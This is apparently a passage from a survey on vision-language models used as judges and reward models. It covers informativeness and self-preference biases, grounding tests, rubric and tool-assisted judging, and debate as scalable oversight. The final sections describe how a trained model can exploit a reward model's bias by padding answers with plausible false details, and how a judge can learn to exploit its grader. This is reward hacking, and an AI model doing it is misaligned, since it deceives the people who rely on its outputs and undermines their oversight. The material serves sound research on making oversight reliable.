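A small difference could mean that the judge neglects the image or that the text is enough to decide many pairs. If one answer contradicts itself or ignores the question, a careful judge doesn't need the image. The answers in these benchmarks differ in ways that predict the label. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, always picking the more informative answer would match 68% of the labels, more than GPT-4o matches with the image. GPT-4o does use images when the wording offers few clues, as in Yasunaga and colleagues' pairs of short factual answers.

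### Informativeness bias

Zou and colleagues define an informative answer as one that goes well beyond a minimal reply by adding facts, explanations or examples. To find the more informative answer in each pair, they gave GPT-4o the question and both answers but no image, and told it to ignore correctness. They then split the pairs into those where people had preferred the more informative answer and those where people had preferred the other one. Informativeness bias is the difference in the judge's accuracy between the two groups:

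$$\text{bias} = \text{Acc}_{\text{more informative preferred}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{less informative preferred}}$$

For GPT-4o on MLLM-as-a-Judge, the bias is 59 points. People preferred the less informative answer in 32% of the pairs. If $x$ is GPT-4o's accuracy on the other 68%, its overall accuracy of 66.45% gives

$$0.68\,x + 0.32\,(x - 59) = 66.45$$

so $x \approx 85.3\%$, and accuracy on the pairs where people preferred the less informative answer is only 26.3%. If the two groups were the same size, overall accuracy would be about 56%. These figures also imply that GPT-4o picked the more informative answer in about 82% of all pairs, compared with 68% for people. The bias is 40.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 29.5 for Phi-4-multimodal, a smaller open model.

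Some of these mistakes don't come from poor vision. One question asks for the name of a park, which the photo doesn't show. GPT-4o picks an answer that makes up a name and claims it is inscribed on a bench. When asked the question directly, it replies that the photo doesn't show the name. Zou and colleagues print several such cases but don't report how common they are.

The bias also grows by up to 18.6 points without the image, which suggests that the image has more influence than the small change in overall accuracy implies. If adding the image to MLLM-as-a-Judge narrowed the bias by 10 points and raised overall accuracy by 1, accuracy would rise by about 8 points where people preferred the less informative answer and fall by about 2 elsewhere. Because the second group is twice as large, its drop offsets most of the gain in overall accuracy.

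### Can length explain it?

More informative answers are usually longer, so Zou and colleagues also measured length bias, the difference in accuracy between pairs where people preferred the longer answer and pairs where they preferred the shorter one. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, length bias was 32.9 points for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each figure is roughly 30 points below the same model's informativeness bias.

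They then had GPT-4o lengthen the shorter answer in each pair by repeating or padding its content, without adding information. They kept the pairs in which the two answers ended up within five words of each other in length. GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge and from 58.6 to 45.5 on VL-RewardBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias fell from 40.6 to 33.7 on the first benchmark and from 31.6 to 26.0 on the second.

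Length therefore explains part of the bias but probably not most of it. Padding also makes an answer worse, which weakens the test. If "Three" becomes three sentences that all give the same count, a judge may reject it for being repetitive rather than for lacking information. This would make the remaining bias look larger than it is. A better test would compare human-written answers of equal length but different amounts of detail.

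### What the bias measure assumes

The formula treats human labels as unbiased by definition. But if a labeller wrongly prefers the four-mug answer for its detail, the pair is counted among those where people preferred the more informative answer, and a judge that makes the same mistake is marked correct. Some of GPT-4o's 85.3% may therefore reflect a preference for detail that it shares with the labellers. Zou and colleagues also corrected labels, so the results depend partly on their own view of which answers were better.

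The 26.3% figure needs similar caution because Zou and colleagues assume that when people prefer the less informative answer, correctness is the main reason. In some pairs, both answers may be correct, and people may just have liked the shorter one. A judge that picks the longer answer in such a pair departs from their preference without missing an error. Sorting the pairs by whether each answer is true of the image would separate these cases.

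GPT-4o is an acceptable measure of informativeness. On 100 pairs from each benchmark, it agreed with human annotators 91% and 94% of the time. Its prompt departs slightly from the definition by also listing conciseness as part of informativeness. Using GPT-4o both to sort the pairs and as one of the judges could inflate its measured bias, because the two prompts share criteria such as depth and level of detail. This overlap can't fully explain the bias, though, because LLaVA-1.6-34B has an even larger bias on MLLM-as-a-Judge, at 60.2 points.

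### Correcting the answers before comparing them

Zou and colleagues tried an obvious remedy, having GPT-4o answer the question itself and then compare both candidates with its own answer, but overall accuracy fell by 1.3 points. Accuracy rose from 26.3% to 31.8% where people preferred the less informative answer, but fell from 85.3% to 80.7% elsewhere. The judge's own answers were usually short, and it rejected true details missing from them.

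Their method, BIRCH, avoids this by building the reference from the two candidates. For the mug photo, it would work as follows:

- The judge corrects each answer against the image. "Three" stays as it is. The longer answer becomes "There are three white ceramic mugs in a row on the wooden table", with a note that the photo shows no blue mug.
- It merges the corrected answers into one reference, which keeps the true details about the material and the table.
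- It compares the original answers with this reference. The four-mug answer now conflicts with a written count, while its mention of a wooden table finds support.

The first two steps take one call to the model and the comparison takes another. For one 8-billion-parameter judge, this increased the time per pair from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds.

| GPT-4o on MLLM-as-a-Judge | Overall | More informative answer preferred | Less informative answer preferred |
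|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% |
| Own answer as reference | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% |
| BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% |

Across eight judges and both benchmarks, BIRCH raised accuracy by 2.6 to 9.8 points. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B gained the most, and the older LLaVA models gained about 3 points. Their smaller gains make sense because a model with poor vision can't write a reliable correction. If it wrongly counts four mugs, the reference will contain the same error. In one of Zou and colleagues' examples, an answer gives 5.2 million likes instead of the 5,200 million shown in an infographic, and the error remains in the reference.

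BIRCH reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Even with the corrected reference, GPT-4o was right on fewer than half of the pairs where people preferred the less informative answer. Still, a gain of 9 points for one extra call is large compared with the gain from most changes to a judge's prompt. BIRCH is therefore a sensible choice for labelling a dataset once, but it costs too much for scoring millions of answers during reinforcement learning.

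### Changing one input at a time

Both studies so far rely on preference labels. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) avoids them by checking whether a judge's score changes when it should. The benchmark has 1,804 samples with images from 29 existing datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new questions, and people helped filter and revise them so that answering would require the image. Three other VLMs then wrote the answers. A judge scores each answer from 1 to 10, once with the original inputs and once after a change.

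Five of the nine changes should lower the score. They blank the image, delete the question, do both, or replace the image or question with an unrelated one. If $y$ is the original score and $\hat{y}$ the new one, the first measure, bias-deviation, is the average of

$$\frac{\max(y - \hat{y},\ 0)}{y - 1}$$

over all samples with an original score above 1. Suppose a judge gives "Three" a 9 with the mug photo. If the score falls to 3 when the image is black, the value is 6/8 = 0.75. If the score stays at 9, the value is 0.

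The other four changes shouldn't matter. They add a caption of the image to the question, add an unrelated image to a text-only task, alter the image's appearance slightly, or write words from the question onto the image. The second measure, bias-conformity, is the average of

$$1 - \frac{|y - \hat{y}|}{\max(y - 1,\ 10 - y)}$$

If a slight change in brightness moves the score from 9 to 8, bias-conformity is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. Higher is better for both bias-conformity and bias-deviation, but their values aren't comparable. A judge that gives every answer a 9 gets a perfect 1 for bias-conformity and 0 for bias-deviation.

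Lee and colleagues tested 26 models, some both with and without extended reasoning. The table's first three result columns show bias-deviation, and the last shows bias-conformity.

| Judge | Image blanked | Unrelated image | Image and question removed | Slightly altered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.988 | 0.889 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with thinking | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.917 | 0.842 |
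| Claude Opus 4.5, without | 0.539 | 0.973 | 0.838 | 0.820 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, without thinking | 0.336 | 0.622 | 0.913 | 0.870 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 0.200 | 0.867 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.147 | 0.250 | 0.373 | 0.931 |
| Average of all judges | 0.287 | 0.516 | 0.547 | 0.835 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and they differ far more here than on ordinary benchmarks. GPT-5.1 deducted only a fifth of the possible points when the image was black, even at high reasoning effort. Extended reasoning helped the Claude models but lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's value from 0.336 to 0.177. LLaVA-Critic-72B was trained as a judge but still had low values for missing and unrelated images.

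A judge may give a low value for a black image because it has to give a number and reasonably grades what it can, such as whether the answer is clear and plausible. When Lee and colleagues let three judges reply "N/A", GPT-5 mini did so on 17% of the samples, Qwen3-VL-8B with thinking on 26% and LLaVA-Critic-7B on 7%. They excluded these samples and found that the overall results changed little. But declining to score is the right response to a missing image, so excluding these samples removes some of the judges' correct responses. If all of GPT-5 mini's refusals came from the three tests with missing inputs, it would have refused about half of the samples in those tests.

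The results with unrelated images are harder to excuse. A judge that receives a photo of a bus and an answer about mugs has enough information to reject the answer, yet GPT-5.1 took off only 30% of the possible points. The judges were much better at noticing an unrelated question, which only requires comparing two pieces of text, and averaged 0.976.

Prompts that make the judge inspect each input help some models. When Lee and colleagues had the judge break the task into criteria, check each input and then combine the results, Qwen3-VL-8B's average over all nine tests rose from 0.660 to 0.726. GPT-5 mini's rose from 0.612 to 0.645, but LLaVA-Critic-7B's hardly changed. *MJ1* (2026) has the judge write down what it observes in the image before checking the claims in each answer. On the reasoning part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, this prompt alone raised accuracy by 1.7 points.

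Lee and colleagues tested judges only on scoring single answers. A judge that compares two answers could ignore the image in other ways, for example by always picking the more informative one.

### Reacting to an image without using its content

A more basic problem with blanking the image as a test is that a judge can react strongly to a missing picture and still pay little attention to what a picture shows. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) found signs of this in four commercial judges, which on average changed 77% of their verdicts when the image was blank but only 57% when it came from a different example. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 90% and 33%.

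In Lee and colleagues' tests, the same model reacted more strongly to an unrelated image than to a blank one. The choice of test images may explain the difference. Khanbayov and Kurban used small sets of similar images, such as charts and maps, so a swapped image was probably less obviously wrong. They also counted any change of verdict, whereas Lee and colleagues counted only lower scores.

The image reliance score has the reverse problem. If removing the image turns 10% of a judge's verdicts from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right, its accuracy stays the same even though a fifth of its verdicts have changed. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar effect in thirteen judges, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The judges had to decide whether a phrase such as "kicked the bucket" was literal or figurative in a sentence, and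 to ignore any image. Adding an image that fitted the sentence's meaning changed 20.5% of the labels, and one that showed the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. Agreement with human labels stayed between 53.7% and 54.7% throughout.

The pictures didn't shift the labels towards the meaning they showed. When the two pictures led to different labels, only 37% of the changes were in that direction. Unlike in VQA, the correct label in this task never depends on the image. But the result still shows that GPT-4o's 1-point drop without the image doesn't measure how many of its verdicts depend on the image.

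### Editing the image so that the answer changes

A more direct test keeps the text fixed and changes the fact that decides whether it is true. For the mug photo, a researcher could add a fourth mug, which makes the four-mug answer's count correct. Khanbayov and Kurban made edits of this kind to 242 images, mostly charts and figures with known values, and had nine judges assess a fixed piece of reasoning before and after. Their grounding score is the share of verdicts that change after the edit, minus the share that change when they only re-encode the image:

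$$\text{grounding score} = P(\text{change after edit}) - P(\text{change after re-encoding})$$

Averaged over four datasets, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.70, GPT-4o 0.43, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.20 and Llama-3.2-Vision-11B −0.01.

A judge that uses images can still get a low grounding score if it doesn't notice the edit. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore added a second test on the original image, in which the judge has to score correct reasoning above a copy of that reasoning with one visual error. If the wording gives nothing away, a judge that can't use the image should succeed at most half the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 87%, GPT-4o 65% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 50%. On 22 questions about maps, Llama-3.2-Vision caught the error every time even though its grounding score was 0. Its numerical scores changed after the edits, but rarely by enough to cross the cut-off that turned a score into a verdict.

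Neither measure predicted how often a judge picked a wrong answer from several candidates. The comparison covered only eight judges, so it could have missed a real relationship.

In *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models, using simple grid games instead of photos. Judges saw the frames of a game and decided whether the player had completed the task. Each success had a matching failure with the same actions but a small change to the game world. When all the frames were in one image, Gemini 3 Flash judged both games correctly in 67% of the pairs. GPT-5.4 did so in only 6%, because it called nearly every game a failure. Qwen3-235B accepted 67% of the successes but also accepted their matching failures, so it got no pair right.

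GPT-4o's result rose from 22% to 72% when it received the frames as separate images, so it evidently could use the images, but not in every format. The results appear to come from only about 18 games per model, and judging a sequence of moves is harder than checking a count, so they are weak evidence of how these models would judge answers about photos.

A developer could adapt the idea to VQA without editing anything, by taking two similar photos, one with three mugs and one with four, and having the judge compare the answers "Three" and "Four" for each. A judge that relies only on the text prefers the same answer both times, so it is right for exactly one photo, however informative or well written either answer is.

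## Judges that misjudge the image, and ways to help them

A judge can rely on the photo and still miscount the mugs in it. More attention to the image doesn't fix this kind of mistake, because the judge misreads what it looks at. The usual remedy is to give the judge additional input, such as a known answer, a checklist, the output of an object detector or another model's objections.

### Errors by type

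The people who checked VL-RewardBench also recorded the type of error in 895 pairs. Of these, 531 involve existence (whether an object is in the image), 184 involve recognition (of text, positions, scenes or faces), 69 involve visual attributes and 60 involve counting. Li and colleagues report that judges were wrong on more than 67% of the existence and recognition pairs, compared with 41.8% of the reasoning pairs. They conclude that perception is the judges' main limitation.

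The comparison is biased against perception, because only the perception pairs went through the benchmark's filter for pairs that small judges get wrong. The strongest judges show no consistent gap between perception and reasoning. GPT-4o did about equally well on hallucination and reasoning, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was wrong more often on the reasoning pairs (36%) than on the hallucination pairs (28%). The error rates therefore show that weaker judges from 2024 tended to fail on the same perception pairs, not that perception is harder than reasoning in general.

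Larger models made fewer perception errors. The error rate on counting fell from 74.1% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL to 55.9% for the 72-billion-parameter version, while reasoning errors fell by an average of only 6 points as models grew. The drop in counting errors amounts to 11 pairs, and the filter inflates it because the smaller model was one of the filter's judges.

### Made-up details in scientific figures

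In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) had eight VLMs describe charts from research papers. GPT-4o graded each description using the chart, an expert's description of it and a checklist of 11 to 15 items. To test this judge, three annotators also graded 120 of the descriptions. The table shows how many descriptions contained each type of error, according to the annotators and to GPT-4o.

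| Type of error | Flagged by people | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 55 | 80 | 47 |
| Visual attribute matched to the wrong element | 68 | 78 | 51 |
| Missing visual feature | 11 | 110 | 11 |
| Hallucinated content | 30 | 3 | 2 |

GPT-4o caught most of the wrong numbers but only 7% of the 30 cases of hallucinated content. With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as 22%. GPT-4o may also have recorded some made-up details as other kinds of error, since it found some inaccuracy in 118 of the 120 descriptions. Oamen and colleagues attribute the misses to GPT-4o accepting plausible inventions as valid.

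A judge that nearly always penalises omissions and rarely penalises inventions encourages the answering model to add plausible details. This resembles informativeness bias, although here the judge had an expert description for comparison. The problem may be smaller with other judges. On a 100-point scale, GPT-4o's scores averaged 15 points below the human scores, while Mistral Large 3's averaged 9.8 points below and correlated more strongly with them (0.80 against 0.68). However, the breakdown by error type covers only GPT-4o.

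### Answers for people who can't check them

Blind and low-vision people often can't check an answer against the scene, so they depend more than other users on someone else to catch errors. *VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on answers about short videos of walking routes, indoor scenes and hands handling objects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 inserted one of 12 types of fault into a good answer, and the judge could name up to two types. Naming two at random would include the right one 16.7% of the time.

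GPT-5.4 identified the fault in 52.6% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had inserted the faults, did so in 45.9%. The best open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 24.6%, and Kimi-VL scored 14.9%, which is below chance. When an answer had two faults, GPT-5.4 found both in only 20.6% of cases. Bad test data explains little of the low accuracy, because two researchers who checked 200 samples found the intended fault in 94.8% of them.

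The judges also often failed to pick the better answer, which is easier than naming the exact fault and is all that a preference label requires. When shown the original answer and the damaged one in both orders, GPT-5.4 chose the original both times in 65.4% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 50.2%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

Missing evidence was one of the hardest faults to identify. In one example, the damaged answer leaves out a seating area and says the path is safe. To notice the omission, a judge has to search the scene for things the answer should have mentioned. But GPT-4o flagged far too many omissions in the scientific figures, where it had a checklist of things to look for. So how often a judge reports omissions seems to depend heavily on whether its prompt lists what an answer should contain.

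### Judges that prefer their own answers

Zhao and colleagues also had each judge compare the dataset's reference answer with one it had written itself. GPT-5.4 chose its own answer in both orders in 94.2% of pairs and the reference answer in 1.0%. Qwen3-VL-8B chose its own in 87.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 73.3%. Kimi-VL was the exception, choosing its own in 14.8% and the reference in 39.0%.

These figures probably overstate self-preference, because nobody checked which answer was better. Some of GPT-5.4's answers may have been more useful than the reference answers, or GPT-5.4 may favor the way VLMs write in general. A simple preference for length is a less likely explanation, since GPT-5.4 consistently chose a padded version of the reference answer over the original in only 2.9% of pairs.

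A better test would have several judges compare the same answers from several VLMs, and have people label the better answer. Self-preference would then be how much a judge favours its own answers beyond what the other judges and the human labels support. The same design could test whether judges favour related models, which Zhao and colleagues didn't measure. GPT-4V's high ratings for its own answers in VLFeedback have the same ambiguity.

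### When agreement is not evidence

Developers may take a judge's approval as a sign that an answer is correct. How much it tells them depends on how often the judge also approves wrong answers. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are correct, $t$ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The chance that an accepted answer is correct is

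$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose 70% of the answers are correct and the judge accepts 90% of these. If it also accepts 10% of the wrong answers, an accepted answer is correct about 95% of the time. If the judge has the same blind spots as the answering model and accepts 90% of the wrong answers, an accepted answer is correct only 70% of the time, the same as without the judge. Acceptance is no evidence of correctness whenever the judge accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate ($t = f$).

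VL-RewardBench gives some evidence that different VLMs share blind spots. Its hallucination pairs were selected because small judges got them wrong. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2-VL-72B weren't used to select the pairs, yet they judged only 34.5% and 32.8% of them correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated to those of the small judges, this selection wouldn't push their accuracy below 50%. Part of the shortfall may come from wrong labels that the human check missed.

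Some shared errors may come from guessing what a picture usually contains. Oamen and colleagues blurred individual chart labels beyond recovery and then asked models about them. GPT-5.2 gave a specific answer in 96% of cases. In one chart, it replaced the blurred "Academic Funding" with "Customer Support", a category that wasn't in the chart. In 71% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that it couldn't tell. A judge that also fills gaps with plausible guesses is probably less likely to reject an answer like GPT-5.2's.

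Adding more judges doesn't solve this problem if they all miscount the same mugs. A remedy has to bring in information the judge lacks or make it examine something it would otherwise miss.

### Reference answers

If a person has noted that an image shows three mugs, the judge can check an answer against that note instead of counting the mugs itself. Factual augmentation applies the same idea by giving a reward model human-written captions.

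Judges are fairly consistent when matching answers to a reference. GPT-4o and Mistral Large 3 separately checked eight VLMs' answers to 344 questions about scientific figures against human-reviewed reference answers. They gave the same verdict 87.2% of the time and ranked the VLMs in the same order. The judges could still make the same mistakes, but a person can check a text comparison without studying the figure.

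A reference answer helps less with long answers because the judge can't use it to check details it doesn't mention. If the reference is "There are three white mugs on the table" and an answer adds a sugar bowl, the judge has to look at the photo again. This may be why GPT-4o, when given an expert description, caught 47 of the 55 descriptions with wrong numbers but only 2 of the 30 with made-up content. The expert's text would often contradict a wrong number, but it wouldn't explicitly rule out every invented detail.

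### A rubric for each question

Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, break the reference into a checklist. Several advanced reasoning models each draft a rubric for an image and a question, and another prompt merges the drafts. Each item has a criterion, a fact to check it against and a weight from 1 to 3. The judge gives the answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each item, and the total is the weighted sum:

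$$r = \sum_k w_k\, s_k$$

A rubric for the mug question might look like this.

| Criterion | Fact | Weight | "Three" | Four-mug answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the number of mugs | Three | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Names the table's material | Wood | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gives the mugs' colour | All white | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **3** | **1.5** |

If the longer answer alone mentioned two more minor details, it would score 3.5 and win despite the wrong count. To guard against this, Yu and colleagues separate essential criteria from additional ones when they build preference pairs. A chosen answer may fall partly short on at most one essential criterion, while a rejected answer must fail at least one or fall partly short on two.

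They tested the rubrics with Qwen3-VL-30B as the judge, leaving out ties. GPT-5.4 judged the same pairs without rubrics.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-30B | Qwen3-VL-30B with rubrics | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench | 75.8% | 82.1% | 81.9% |
| VL-RewardBench | 65.5% | 73.5% | 78.3% |
| MLLM-as-a-Judge | 70.7% | 69.1% | 70.4% |
| VisionArena votes | 74.1% | 75.5% | 74.3% |
| WildVision votes | 72.5% | 73.9% | 69.8% |
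| Mean | 71.7% | 74.8% | 74.9% |

The gains are clear only on the first two benchmarks, where more of the labels depend on correctness. The gains on users' votes come from 1,200 pairs per site and could be due to chance. The loss on MLLM-as-a-Judge may be because its labels usually favour the more informative answer, while a rubric gives no credit for details it doesn't list.

With rubrics, Qwen3-VL-32B, which was already a better judge, improved by only about 1 point on average, from 73.9% to 75.1%. It scored 74.5% when asked to reason before judging but given no rubric. The same instruction lowered the 30-billion-parameter model's average to 69.2%, so the rubrics do more than make a judge reason for longer.

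Much of their benefit probably comes from the models that write them, which look at the image and record the facts for a weaker judge to read. In the near tie with GPT-5.4, therefore, the small judge had help from advanced models, while the much larger GPT-5.4 had none.

If a rubric's writers misread the image, the judge is told to trust their mistake. For example, if they miscount the mugs in an image as four, the rubric gives "four" the highest weight and the correct answer fails. Yu and colleagues merge drafts from several models partly to avoid persistent perception errors, but this works only if the models make different errors. Where trustworthy human annotations exist, they base the rubric on those instead, which is safer.

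A rubric suits a developer who needs to score many answers to the same question, because the models write it once and the judge can reuse it for every answer.

### Extracting evidence before the verdict

Specialised vision tools can supply facts about an image without relying on the judge's own reading of it. Zhao and colleagues built an agent around the judge that works in four stages:

- The judge reads only the text and looks for faults of form, such as repetition.
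- Separate tools detect objects, estimate their distance and position, and track them through the video.
- The judge uses this evidence to check the answer's perception, its reasoning and the actions it recommends, in separate steps.
- The agent reports the two faults with the highest confidence.

With the agent, the share of single faults that Qwen3-VL-8B identified rose by 3.2 to 6.4 percentage points, depending on the type of video. GPT-5.4's share rose by 2.4 to 6.0 points. Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B on 10,000 examples had changed its accuracy by less than a point.

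In a smaller test with Qwen3-VL-8B, the full agent identified 29.8% of the faults. Without the tools, it identified 25.9%, about a point more than the plain judge had in the main test. With the tools but without the separate steps, it identified 21.1%, less than the plain judge. Evidently, a small judge given a list of detections also needs instructions on what to check against them.

The agent takes 64 to 124 seconds per answer, compared with 13.5 for the plain judge. It also inherits the tools' mistakes, so if the detector misses an object, the answer may seem to have made it up.

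Zhao and colleagues then rewrote answers using feedback from either the plain judge or the agent. Two blind or low-vision people each compared 20 pairs of rewritten answers. They preferred the answer based on the agent's feedback 67.5% of the time and the one based on the plain judge's feedback 17.5% of the time. They rated clarity, helpfulness, practicality and safety but didn't verify the visual content, so the results show which answers they preferred, not which were correct.

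### Making the judge point

A judge can also learn to show where the error is. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-M1*, trained VLMs to decide whether an image fits a prompt and, if it doesn't, to draw a box around the faulty region. The reward for the box is its intersection over union with the correct one:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area covered by either box}}$$

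If two 100×100-pixel boxes are offset horizontally by 50 pixels, they overlap on 5,000 pixels and together cover 15,000, so their IoU is 0.33. A program can compute this, whereas a written explanation needs another model to grade it. That model can make mistakes, and the judge in training can learn to exploit them.

Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on an image-checking test rose from 65.4% to 67.1% with boxes and 67.0% with written explanations. The boxes cut the time per training step from 11.1 to 8.7 minutes. In both versions, the model earned a reward for its explanation or box only if its verdict was right. When Zhang and colleagues trained the verdict and the box as separate tasks, accuracy reached 68.0%.

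The separately trained model improved on counting (48.9% to 56.5%) but got worse on mazes (42.0% to 38.0%). The main comparison doesn't include a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained on verdicts alone, so some of the overall gain may come from the extra training rather than the boxes.

This method checks generated images against prompts, but it could be adapted to VQA. For the four-mug answer, a judge would have to draw a box around each mug, and a program or a person could then check whether any box was empty or two boxes covered the same mug. Boxes are less useful when an answer says something is absent, because there may be nothing to draw a box around. Training would also require images with correctly labelled boxes.

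### Debate between models that see the image

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks one. Debate is meant to let a weaker judge supervise stronger models, because each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) applied this to VQA with four VLMs of about 7 billion parameters and a 32-billion-parameter judge that reads only text.

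Two VLMs debated only the questions on which they disagreed, each defending its own answer. The judge read both models' descriptions of the image and two rounds of argument. It rated the arguments for relevance, plausibility, detail and consistency with the descriptions. In the comparison method, consultancy, a single VLM argued for its answer while the judge asked questions.

| VLM | Its own accuracy on disputed questions | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
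|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

Debate helped weak VLMs most, partly because their opponents were usually better. Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest VLM, gained 5.5 points, and debate beat consultancy by only 0.6 points for it. When one debater was much better than the other, as with Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo-7B-O on MME's yes-or-no questions, the verdict could be worse than the better model's own answers.

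Fine-tuning LLaVA-OneVision on the judge's reasoning also raised its average accuracy on datasets left out of training from 63.2% to 67.5%.

However, this form of debate can't catch errors that both models share. If both VLMs miscount the mugs as four, they don't debate and the wrong answer stands. Suppose two models agree on 70 of 100 questions and are wrong on 14 of those. If debate raises accuracy on the other 30 from 55.0% to 60.5%, it corrects fewer than two answers and leaves all 14 shared mistakes in place. Adhikari and Lapata also warn that an eloquent model can mislead the judge with a hallucinated description, because the judge has no image to check it against.

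### When the judge can see for itself

Debate may help mostly by giving the judge information it lacks. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. Debate helped when only the debaters could read an article needed for the answer. When the judge had the same material as the debaters, debate had a small advantage or none.

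The nine tasks included MMMU, in which the judge could see the images. But the only judge that accepted images was Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters, so the image results don't show whether debate helps a judge that can see the images but is weaker than the debaters.

Kenton and colleagues found that debate had a clearer advantage over consultancy. When a lone consultant chose which answer to defend, it convinced the judge equally often whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent present, the judge was much better at rejecting a wrong choice, though slightly worse at accepting a right one.

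In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate as a source of reward labels on programming and logic problems without photos. One model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker judge labels it correct or incorrect. They scored the labels by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions.

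Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, although one of these gains halved with a simpler prompt. It made no clear difference in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the explanation is plausible.

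In the successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. When the judge provides the reward, each wrong answer it accepts trains the answering model to repeat the mistake. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

For VQA, the results of Elasky and colleagues favour having a model with better vision write one critique for a judge that can inspect the image. If the critic objects that the fourth mug is a reflection, the judge can look at that part of the photo, whereas a text-only judge can only decide whether the objection sounds convincing. Requiring the critic to draw a box around the object would make its claim easier to check, though none of these three debate studies tried this.

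No combination of models can reveal an error that all of them make. To estimate how common such errors are, people have to check a random sample of the answers that the judge accepted, including those on which every model agreed. If they find 40 wrong answers in a sample of 200, the true error rate among accepted answers is probably between 15% and 26%.

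## What happens when a model is trained on the reward

The answers in a test set are fixed, so a reward model's mistakes there only lower its accuracy. During training, its mistakes also change what the model being trained writes, because reinforcement learning makes the highest-scoring answers more likely even when their scores are too high. After many updates, the trained model may write mostly answers that the reward model overrates, even if such answers were too rare in the test set to affect the reward model's accuracy much.

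### How a small bias grows

Suppose a reward for the mug question gives 2 points for the right count and 0.3 points for each extra detail, true or false. If no answer in the test has more than six details, the details add at most 1.8 points, so the reward ranks every answer with the right count above every answer with a wrong one. Its pairwise accuracy on these pairs is 100%.

Suppose the answering model counts correctly 60% of the time and gets one detail in ten wrong. Adding details is much easier for it than learning to count better.

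| Details per answer | Average reward | Right count | Right count and no false detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 60% | 49% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 60% | 35% |
| 10 | 4.2 | 60% | 21% |

The reward more than triples while the share of fully correct answers falls by about two thirds. An answer with a wrong count and seven details now also outscores a plain "Three", 2.1 points to 2.

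GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question, can magnify a tiny bias. If the model gives the same count in all eight of its answers, their rewards differ only in the points for detail. GRPO divides these differences by their standard deviation, so a bonus of 0.03 per detail affects training as much as a bonus of 0.3.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits the damage. In the exact solution from which DPO is derived, the best model multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ before rescaling. With $\beta = 0.1$, adding one extra detail makes an answer about 20 times more probable relative to the same answer without it. With $\beta = 1$, the factor is only 1.35. But raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 also limits useful changes, cutting the factor for a correct count from almost 500 million to about 7.

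### Gains from a learned reward

Training on a learned reward can still improve a model. Zhang and colleagues used BaseReward to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO, sampling eight answers per question. The questions covered perception, charts and reasoning, and all had known answers, so the researchers could compare three rewards:

- **Rule:** 1 if the answer exactly matches the known answer, otherwise 0.
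- **BaseReward:** the reward model's score.
- **Hybrid:** 1 for an exact match, otherwise $\sigma(r)$, where $r$ is BaseReward's score.

The table shows results on a maths test, two conversation tests and a hallucination test. Higher is better on all of them.

| Reward | MathVista | WildVision win rate | LLaVA-Wild | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.8 | 48.4 | 82.3 | 43.1 |
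| Rule | 63.1 | 46.4 | 80.3 | 46.3 |
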